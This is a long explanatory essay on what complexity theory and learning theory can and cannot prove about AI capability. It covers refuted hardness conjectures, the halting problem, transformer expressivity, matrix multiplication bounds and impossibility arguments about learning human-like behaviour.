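The exponents may keep falling. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) followed within weeks with a different method, and Chukhin lists several other simplifications and faster versions.

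For 3-SAT, Dias and Lima calculated how large a puzzle must be before OpenAI's general bound is better than trying every setting. The puzzle needs more than 10^32 switches if C is 2, and about 10^126 if C is 3. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. They also worked out the actual constants for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. For these, the proof guarantees an improvement only when the total number of switches and rules takes more than a billion binary digits to write down.

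The proof guarantees this much, but the algorithm might do better. Chukhin cites a later paper that lowers the corresponding threshold for Anthropic's version. But engineers already solve many large puzzles of this type with programs that search cleverly and learn from dead ends, and Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs.

The refutations therefore removed four limits but had almost no practical effect. The limits had never constrained practice much, because they concerned how worst-case running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large. The benefits may come later and indirectly. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the mathematical results that OpenAI had released earlier in October, but he expected people who understood the new ideas to do useful things with them.

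### Can the attention result be rebuilt?

Haverbeck and colleagues proved that if SETH is true, no fast method can guarantee a useful approximation of attention. The theorem is still correct, but because SETH is false, it no longer supports that conclusion. SETH being false is no reason to reject the conclusion either, because none of the new algorithms speeds up attention. Fortnow makes the same point about everything researchers had derived from ETH and SETH.

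The obvious replacement for SETH is the *orthogonal vectors conjecture*. Under this conjecture, for every fixed δ above zero there is a constant c such that no method can solve orthogonal vectors in n^(2−δ) steps when the vectors have c·log n digits. Williams's reduction shows that SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that the 2023 proof by Alman and Song uses orthogonal vectors as an intermediate step between SETH and attention. If the proof starts from the conjecture instead of SETH, the refutations do not affect its result.

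The same repair should work for the stronger result. Haverbeck and colleagues' paper of September 2026 assumes SETH only to obtain Rubinstein's theorem on close pairs, which Alman and Song also used. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is enough to establish that theorem for Alman and Song's proof, it should be enough for this one too.

It is harder to judge how far to trust the new premise. Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed seven problems on which progress had stalled. Their method sped up five of them, but not orthogonal vectors. Chukhin reports that the new algorithms for 3-SAT are not known to help with orthogonal vectors either. The best available method is faster than n squared time by a power of n that shrinks as the vectors get longer, which is consistent with the conjecture.

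There are also proofs for restricted types of computer. Chukhin showed that a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs nearly n squared components to solve orthogonal vectors, if the vectors are somewhat longer than the conjecture requires. Trying every pair takes only three layers, so exhaustive search is close to the best possible for such circuits.

3SUM and shortest paths had similar support, though. Researchers had proved that any method for shortest paths that only adds and compares path lengths needs about n cubed steps, and they had a comparable result for 3SUM. The new algorithms do not contradict these proofs, because they convert the numbers into a network without lengths and count triangles in it, which the restricted models of computation in the proofs did not allow. The orthogonal vectors conjecture now has the same kinds of evidence that the 3SUM conjecture had in September: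 years of failed attempts, a group of related problems and some proofs about restricted models.

If the conjecture were disproved in the same way as the 3SUM conjecture, the running time of attention might drop from n squared to something like n^1.999, which would make no practical difference to people who build language models. A drop to n^1.5 would matter a great deal, because it would cut the number of steps for a million-token text by a factor of a thousand, ignoring overhead.

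### Replacement conjectures

The most developed proposal goes back to a conjecture older than ETH, now called the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no method solves switch puzzles of total length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. OpenAI's algorithm is far too slow to refute this, because its exponent is n divided by something that grows more slowly than any power of n. The exponent therefore stays above n^0.99, for example, once n is large enough.

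Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, proved that the old Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is equivalent to a weakened form of ETH that several researchers had suggested after the refutation. They also gave a general method for converting results based on ETH into results based on SH. For example, ETH had implied that deciding whether three colours are enough for a map-like network of n points takes 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c. Under SH it takes more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The exponent is slightly smaller, but the practical conclusion is the same. The method covers many of the hundreds or thousands of results that had used ETH, and Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline about decades of research becoming "irrelevant".

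The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to show that attention needs nearly n^2 steps. A method that solved orthogonal vectors in n^1.9 steps would solve switch puzzles in 2^(0.95N) steps, which the hypothesis allows. A limit of nearly n^2 requires a premise that rules out even a small fixed saving in that exponent.

Two other conjectures do rule this out. One, which Marek Cygan and colleagues proposed in 2016, covers puzzles whose rules can have any length. The October algorithms work only for rules of fixed length, so this conjecture is still open, but researchers lack the tools to derive many of the usual results from it. The other covers a family of puzzles whose rules slowly get longer as the number of switches grows. Zhou used it to recover the claim that counting the edits needed to turn one string of n symbols into another takes nearly n squared steps. His argument also shows that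 the orthogonal vectors problem is hard, but only for longer vectors than the attention proofs use.

Gasarch suggested simply lowering the exponents and conjecturing that no method solves 3SUM in n^(1.5−ε) steps, or shortest paths in n^(2.5−ε). He added that the 3SUM conjecture would hold at least until an AI found a method with an exponent of 1.499999.

A new conjecture set just beyond the latest record has not yet survived any attempts to refute it. In the following weeks, Chan and colleagues also refuted the generalisation of the 3SUM conjecture from three numbers to any larger odd number, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted a conjecture about finding tightly connected groups in networks. Brunner and colleagues end their paper with a "line of succession" of weaker hypotheses in case the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails as well.

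Conjectures can also turn out to be true. Gasarch notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, one of his four favourite hardness assumptions, was proved in October. It implies that many problems are hard even to solve approximately. In November OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication without relying on any conjecture.

### Why Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP

None of these refutations brings P = NP much closer. With 1,000 switches and a generous value of 1 for the constant C in OpenAI's bound, the exponent falls from 1,000 to about 735. That leaves 2^735 steps, or roughly 10^221, whereas a polynomial method that took n cubed steps would need a billion.

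The refutation of ETH also doesn't give faster algorithms for many other problems in NP. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through n cities. One can translate this problem into 3-SAT, but the translation needs so many switches that the new algorithm is slower than existing methods. Speeding up all of NP in this way would require an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

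Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP mainly because of an intuition. If P = NP, some efficient algorithm can find a needle in a haystack with almost no structure to guide the search, and this "just doesn't seem possible" to him. He acknowledges that this is not a proof. A proof would have to show that every conceivable efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network, and he points out that nobody really understands why neural networks can do what they do. He doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

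Recent progress has not changed his mind. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for machines that can only add and multiply. Fortnow considered it the most important result of the year in his field, but he thinks its methods cannot handle everything that ordinary computers do. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems before the October release and reported results on 372. Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP was not among the 372 and said OpenAI had surely tried it.

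Support for ETH also rested roughly on an intuition about what seems possible, and that intuition failed. The case for P ≠ NP is stronger, for the reason Gasarch found most compelling. People from many fields have looked for fast methods for thousands of seemingly different problems, and success with any one of them would have settled the question for all. P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, so any limit on AI derived from it is conditional.

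A proof of P ≠ NP would show that no efficient method solves every case of a problem like 3-SAT. Fortnow stresses that programs and neural networks could still work perfectly well on the cases people care about.

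## Proven theorems about what computers cannot do

Some limits on computers have been proven without relying on any conjecture. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that other problems can be solved, but only slowly. No new algorithm can refute these theorems the way the October algorithms refuted ETH, so they seem to be a better basis for claims about how capable AI can become.

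### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops. One that counts upwards until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen. To prove that no program can do this, suppose that one exists and build a case that it gets wrong:

1. Call the supposed program H. Given a program P and an input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
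2. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as its own input. Write a new program, D, which reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if it were run on its own text.
3. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. Whatever H answers about this case, D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong, which contradicts step 1.

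Mathematicians call this method diagonalization. The proof requires only that H be a program, and a neural network running on a computer is one. Better training or faster chips would not remove the limit, so it is fundamental.

Hartmanis and Stearns added a clock. Let a program E read the text of a program P, run P on that text for about n³ steps, where n is the length of the text, and give the opposite answer if P finishes in time. No program that always finishes within n² steps can match E on every input, because E has time to run it and contradict it. Their general result is the *time hierarchy theorem*. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) times log f(n), then some yes-or-no problem has a method that takes about g(n) steps but none that takes only f(n). (This is the version for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it covers any ordinary function g.)

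Some problems therefore take exponential time whether or not P = NP. The theorem gives only artificial examples like E, but reductions have shown that a few natural problems are at least as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that determining who wins from a given chess position takes exponential time as the board grows.

### Hard problems with easy cases

Since the late 1990s, computers have nevertheless played chess better than any person. The chess theorem is about perfect play from every position on boards of every size, whereas a chess program only has to beat its opponent on the standard 64-square board.

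Turing's theorem rules out a program that always correctly answers whether any given program will halt. A checker that may answer "don't know" can be right about everything else, and Microsoft built one in the 2000s to find device drivers that might hang. In 2024 an online group called bbchallenge settled the halting problem for every Turing machine with five internal states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. There are about 17 trillion of these machines, and the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps.

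Neither theorem shows how often the hard cases occur in practice. Guerzhoy found the same gap in many arguments against language models. Even the ones he could state precisely were far from proofs, usually because worst-case results do not cover the average case or because cognitive scientists cannot yet define the task well enough.

The theorems also apply to people if human thought is computable, meaning that some program could in principle imitate it, however slowly. Suppose a mathematician could solve the halting problem for every program. A program that imitated her could solve it too, which is impossible. A limit that people share cannot explain why AI would stop short of human ability.

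### Penrose's dissent

The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human thought is not computable. His argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and one version uses the halting problem.

Suppose that a program A captures every method by which mathematicians can establish that a program runs forever. By diagonalization, one can write a program K that stops if and only if A establishes that K runs forever. If A is sound, meaning that it never establishes anything false, it cannot establish that K runs forever, because K would then stop. K therefore runs forever. But we have just established this, so A does not capture all our methods. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not a program, and he looks for its source in physics that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thought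 may still be some other kind of computation.

The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that we have shown only that K runs forever *if A is sound*. A program can prove that conditional statement as well as we can. To conclude that K runs forever without assuming that A is sound, mathematicians would have to know that a complete description of their own reasoning contains no mistakes. Nobody has such a description, and careful people have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

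Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that their settled methods are sound. This may be true, but his argument also requires that mathematicians know their methods are sound, and that premise is neither a theorem nor a law of nature.

AI's recent mathematics doesn't refute Penrose, because his argument is about truths outside a formal system. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a Lean version of 17 million lines, according to Computational Complexity. Anything Lean can check lies inside a formal system. The proof does show that machines could still do an enormous amount of mathematics even if Penrose is right.

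### Sikka and Sikka on computation per token

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka apply the time hierarchy theorem to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which includes the attention step. The argument has four premises:

1. For a text of N tokens, one pass through the model takes a number of operations proportional to N².
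2. Some tasks need more than that, for instance n³ steps.
3. The model has to do the task within that amount of computation.
4. A model that cannot do a task gives a wrong answer, or "hallucinates".

They conclude that language models will fail at tasks above a certain complexity and will also be unable to check other systems' answers to those tasks.

The first premise accurately describes a design. The second follows from the time hierarchy theorem, but the theorem does not identify which everyday tasks are that demanding. One of the Sikkas' examples is the textbook method for multiplying two matrices, which takes n³ steps. The number of steps in one method doesn't show how many the task requires, and faster methods have existed since 1969.

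Another problem with the example is that, by operation count, a single pass does far more work than the task requires. Writing out two 100-by-100 tables of numbers takes at least 20,000 tokens, so attention makes about 400 million comparisons in each layer. The textbook method for multiplying the tables needs only a million multiplications.

The ceiling depends mostly on the third premise. Carlini's point about written working applies to that premise, because the model makes a fresh pass for every token of working. The Sikkas argued that even when models write out long working before they answer, each step still has the same limit, and the models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks.

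The first half of that reply fails because it would apply equally to an ordinary processor, which also does a small, fixed amount of work at each step. What a machine can compute depends on how many steps it can take. The second half is a fair practical point, since a task of a billion steps is far too long to write out one token at a time. But a model with access to a computer can write a short program and run it, which leaves only the limits of ordinary computers. Vishal Sikka accepts that components built around a language model can overcome the limit he describes.

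The fourth premise is also doubtful, because a model can decline to answer. Whether training makes it guess instead is a question about learning, which has its own theorems.

The example about checking answers illustrates Guerzhoy's in-between class of arguments. It is very hard for a language model to confirm in one pass that a proposed tour of many cities is the shortest possible, and no fast method is known for any other computer either.

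### What one pass can compute

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal make a stronger argument, based on the order of the operations. A transformer processes all the tokens within a layer at once, but it runs its layers one after another, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. A single pass is therefore poorly suited to a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

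*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) compares transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of levels and a polynomial number of gates. If a transformer processing n tokens stores each number in about log n bits, a few levels of threshold gates can imitate each of its layers. Such a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so every problem it can solve in one pass is in TC⁰.

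Finding a useful task outside TC⁰ is harder. One candidate is working out the final order of five different cups in a row after n instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get slowly deeper as the input grows. Most researchers believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

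| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| The number of layers is fixed | Design |
| Each number has about log n bits | Design, slightly idealised |
| One pass then lies in TC⁰ | Theorem |
| The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ | Conjecture |
| The model answers in one pass, without tools | Way of using it |

Part of the result does not depend on any conjecture. Every problem in TC⁰ can be solved with very little memory, and a counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem for memory proves that some problems need much more. One of these is deciding, when two players take turns setting the switches of a 3-SAT puzzle, whether the first player can force every rule to be obeyed. No fixed transformer can decide this for puzzles of every size in a single pass.

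Even if the missing conjecture were proved, the limit it sets for the cup problem would be loose. A parallel method can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so a million instructions take only 20 rounds. If each round needed four layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle handle 2^25 instructions, or about 33 million. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that models can solve problems of this type if the number of layers grows with log n.

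### Once the model writes its working

The cup problem is easy for a model that is allowed to write down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction, so no single pass has to carry out a long chain of steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps depends on the number of steps. It gains little from about log n steps, where n is the length of the input. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can solve the cup problem and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. With polynomially many steps, a slightly idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's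 steps and using attention to look up what was last written at each position on the tape.

Without the assumption that the model answers in a single pass, the limit rises to that of any computer running in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable parameter settings exist, but training might not find them.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that included rearranging five objects. Models with few layers did badly when they had to answer immediately, but were much more accurate when they wrote out intermediate results first.

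The Sikkas cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of discs, and telling them the procedure did not help.

Some of the largest puzzles were impossible because their solutions were longer than the models' 64,000-token output limit. A Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, which is more than 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move. But accuracy also fell on puzzles whose solutions fit within the limit. Small error rates could explain much of that drop. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten discs and almost no chance of completing 32,767. This buildup of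 errors is a weakness in long tasks, but no theorem keeps the error rate at 0.1%.

### How many multiplications a matrix product needs

Matrix multiplication, the Sikkas' example, is also the main operation in neural networks. In late 2026, AI systems settled how fast it can be done, at least for one kind of machine.

The textbook method for multiplying two n × n tables computes each entry of the product from a row of the first and a column of the second, using n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications, or eight for 2 × 2 tables. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, could not find a proof, and then discovered a way to do it with seven.

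The saving grows with larger tables because Strassen's method can treat each quarter of a table as a single entry. Doubling the width then makes the number of multiplications seven times as large, instead of eight. Multiplying two tables 1,024 numbers wide takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion, and for tables n numbers wide the count grows as n^2.81. The method also needs extra additions, but adding two tables takes only n² steps, so the additions do not affect the exponent.

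Researchers had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.376 by 1990, but then progress almost stopped. Google DeepMind's record of August 2026 was 2.37118. In October, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is achievable, but its proof did not construct a method for achieving it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) give explicit methods.

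Pass starts with polynomials, which you can treat as lists of numbers. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c+1₎. You can do this with c multiplications instead of c + 1 by multiplying A by the differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z shifts a list along by one place. If you shift the results by increasing amounts and add them up, everything cancels except A·P₁ at one end and A·P₍c+1₎ at the other. Once you know A·P₁, you can use these results to find the other products in turn.

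If c is large enough, there is a gap of zeros between the two ends. Pass uses a slightly altered input to put the middle part of one more product into that gap. So c multiplications yield c + 2 results, and repeating the trick in many variables compounds the gain. The exponent he can reach is anything above

1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.367 for c = 10, already below the August record. It is 2.261 for c = 100, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

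### A lower bound that meets it

On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot fall to 2. Many researchers had expected it to fall that far, though no further, since a method has to produce n² entries. The proof covers arithmetic circuits, which combine the entries of the tables by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Any such circuit for the problem needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, even without counting additions.

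*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the 111-page proof. If some method had an exponent below 2.25, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The Lean proof covers the exponent for circuits without division, and the written proof adds division and the exact count.

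For arithmetic circuits the bound is therefore tight. Methods exist for every exponent above 2.25 and for none below it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called the lower bound a bigger shock than the value, because he had never expected proving that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident it was 2.

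Before the proof, Gasarch guessed from how the numbers looked, writing on the blog Computational Complexity that 2.37117 was too ugly to be optimal but 2.25 was pretty enough. He was right this time, but a result in the same October release had improved on n log n, a pretty bound for multiplying two n-digit numbers.

### Hidden constants and ordinary computers

Even a tight exponent leaves a lot of room at the sizes people use.

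| Method or bound | Multiplications for two tables 10,000 numbers wide |
|---|---|
| Textbook method | 10^12 |
| Strassen's method | About 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Method with exponent 2.25 | 10^9 times a hidden constant |
| OpenAI's lower bound | 5 × 10^8 |
| Earlier lower bound of 2.5 n² | 2.5 × 10^8 |

The new lower bound does not rule out a method 2,000 times better than the textbook one. For tables less than 625 numbers wide, it is weaker than Markus Bläser's older bound of 2.5n².

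Whether the new method is practical depends on its hidden constant. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, it beats the textbook method only if the constant is below 1,000. If the constant were a million, the tables would have to be 100 million numbers wide before the new method caught up, and storing one at two bytes per number would take 20 petabytes. Pass describes his algorithm as "galactic", with enormous constants. AI chips also have circuits designed for the textbook method.

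The bound could also fail to apply to an ordinary computer, which doesn't have to treat each number as a single unit. It can inspect individual digits, look things up in a table or pack several small numbers into one. The new 3SUM algorithm got around the bounds for restricted machines in much this way. Computational Complexity notes that nobody has proved a comparable bound for Boolean circuits, which work on single bits, so an exponent of 2 remains possible there. According to Gasarch, most people expect 2.25 to hold for Boolean circuits too, but think a proof will take a long time.

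OpenAI's proof slightly narrowed the gap that Chukhin described in knowledge of general circuits. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), the part of the proof about lists implies that checking a list for duplicates needs Boolean circuits that grow faster than linearly with the input's length. The extra growth is only a small power of the logarithm of that length, and the proof does not give the exponent.

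Neural networks also don't need to multiply arbitrary tables of numbers exactly. Developers already round the numbers heavily, and they can train models whose tables are mostly zeros. The bound applies to the number of multiplications in an exact calculation, which is only loosely connected to how capable a model can become.

### The permanent and the determinant

A day before the matrix result, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved another lower bound for arithmetic circuits, Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s that VP differs from VNP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have almost the same formula. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up every product that takes one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign.

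A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs make it possible to calculate the determinant of an n × n table in about n³ steps, without listing the products. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, and it includes the determinant. VNP is a class that appears larger and also includes the permanent. The new theorem shows that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent, except in number systems where plus and minus are the same.

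Unlike the matrix bound, this one is loose. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Anthropic's minimum for a table n numbers wide as growing like an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while the best known method takes about 2^n steps. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, the minimum would be about 3 million operations for a table 1,000 numbers wide, and would exceed n³ only for tables more than 134 million numbers wide.

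Both proofs end with diagonalization, the method used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. But Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog why the result does not apply to ordinary computers. Arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than circuits that handle bits, and they are easier to analyse. One can test whether an arithmetic circuit always outputs zero by running it on random numbers, while the same question for logic circuits is as hard as 3-SAT.

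Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new theorem raised it to 96%.

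## Theorems about what can be learned from data

Even if some setting of a language model's parameters would perform a task, training still has to find that setting from examples. Guerzhoy traced a surprising share of the arguments against language models to this step. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies this step, has impossibility theorems that people have used to argue that no AI can learn to behave like a person, and that language models will always make things up.

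### No free lunch on two bits

The best-known of these theorems is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. A learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and has to predict the answers for the rest. Wolpert proved that if you average over every rule that could connect inputs to answers, all learners do equally well on the inputs they have not seen. When the answers are yes or no, they are right half the time on average.

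A case with two-bit inputs is small enough to check by hand. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), so there are 16 possible rules. Suppose a learner has seen that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1. Four rules fit. Learner A assumes that the answer copies the second bit, so it predicts 0 for 10 and 1 for 11. Learner B predicts 1 for 10 and 0 for 11.

| Rule that fits the examples | Answer for 10 | Answer for 11 | A's correct predictions | B's correct predictions |
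|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only for the input 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the second bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 if at least one bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 |

Any other way of predicting also averages one out of two, because for each unseen input, half of the remaining rules give 0 and half give 1. This holds whatever answers the learner saw first, so the average over all 16 rules is one half.

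The result depends on giving every rule the same weight. Suppose instead that the only possible rules are the six that depend on at most one of the bits: always 0, always 1, copy either bit, or reverse either bit. Only "copy the second bit" fits the two examples, so A gets both predictions right and B gets both wrong. A also does better than B if the other rules are possible but less likely. If "copy the second bit" has a 70% chance of being the true rule and the other three rules that fit the examples have 10% each, A is right 80% of the time and B 20%.

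For longer inputs, an average that weights all rules equally is almost entirely an average over rules with no pattern for a learner to find. A rule for ten-bit inputs is a list of 1,024 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^1024 rules. There are fewer than 2^1001 computer programs of 1,000 bits or less, so at most about one rule in 8 million has a description even 24 bits shorter than its list of answers.

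The theorem does rule out a learner that beats chance without assuming anything about the world. The assumptions built into a learner are its *inductive bias*. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a 2024 paper published in a journal in 2026, Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. Researchers think this bias is why the networks are so easy to train on photographs. Guerzhoy follows the philosopher David Hume in treating the success of learning from experience as a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who claims that learning must fail at some task therefore needs evidence about our universe.

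Brcic and Yampolskiy include the no-free-lunch theorems for learning and for optimization in their list of proven impossibility results. The next entry is two results showing that free lunches exist in some other settings, such as continuous spaces.

### How many examples a learner needs

Other theorems give a minimum number of examples. The minimum depends on how varied the possible rules are, and the usual measure of this is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The VC dimension is 4 for the 16 rules on two bits and 2 for the six simpler rules. The six rules produce all four patterns on the inputs 00 and 01, but they are too few to produce all eight patterns on any three inputs.

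In 1989 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved the standard lower bound. Let d be the VC dimension and ε the highest error rate you will accept, up to one eighth. In the worst case, a learner that has to reach ε with 99% reliability needs at least

(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples. If d is 1,001 and ε is 1%, that is 3,125 examples. The proof constructs a case in which fewer are not enough:

1. Take 1,001 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Let one of them come up 92% of the time, and let the other 1,000 share the remaining 8% equally.
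2. Toss a coin to decide the answer for each input. Some rule is bound to fit, because every pattern is possible.
3. Draw 3,125 examples. Only about 250 of them will be of the rare inputs, so on average at least 750 rare inputs remain unseen.
4. The learner can only guess the answers for those, and gets half of them wrong. Its error rate is therefore about 3%, three times the target.

This bound does not depend on any unproven conjecture, and it is tight up to a constant factor in the worst case. But in that case coin tosses decide the answers, as in the no-free-lunch setting.

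In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image network on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The network learned all 50,000 random labels but did no better than chance on new photographs. When they trained the same network on the correct labels, it classified more than 85% of new photographs correctly. The network and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so a formula containing only d and ε could not have predicted the difference.

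Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the rule in a reasonable time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a pattern that recurs in computer science, statistics and physics. Learning is impossible with too few examples and possible in principle but intractable with more, and a small further increase can then make it much faster. The best-known argument that AI cannot learn to be human-like is about the computing time that learning requires.

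### Dr. Ingenia's task

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They claim to prove that the engineer still cannot build a human-like AI in a feasible amount of time.

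They define a situation as a string of n bits. Some behaviours from a fixed set are human-like in that situation. The engineer can draw random pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. The task is to produce a program of at most K bits that chooses a human-like behaviour in a random situation slightly more often than chance. The margin over chance can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^c for some constant c, and the engineer needs to succeed only occasionally.

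This standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which ten are human-like. A program that picks at random is right 1% of the time. If situations are n = 1,000 bits long and the required margin over chance is 1/n², the program needs to be right only 1.0001% of the time.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction from a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Its input is a source of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The reduction has four steps:

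1. Suppose that a fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, it almost certainly doesn't.

A fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Hirahara (2022) had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard, in the sense that a fast randomized method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

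The last premise is that no such methods exist for all of NP. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that polynomial-time methods can solve using random numbers, with a small chance of error. The premise is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and also unproven. The refutations of October 2026 did not affect it, because the new methods for 3-SAT take far longer than polynomial time.

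van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single human capacity such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to show that they differ from people.

### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy objects that D changes meaning between the statement of the task and the proof. In the statement, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but step 2 gives the learning method labelled strings unrelated to people. A method that worked only on human behaviour could fail on those strings, and the reduction would then be invalid.

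The proof therefore needs a method that can learn *any* distribution a computer can sample from efficiently. It shows that, if NP ⊄ BPP, no fast method can do this. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known something similar since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

He also shows that the same argument leads to false conclusions. If you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, every step of the proof stays the same. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. It would also imply that no computer can feasibly learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

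Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their result is a minimum for the real difficulty, because their hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has cleaner data and a lower standard to meet than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task harder in another way, by requiring one method to handle every distribution. If he is right, the result may not be a minimum, because the real task could be easier than Dr. Ingenia's.

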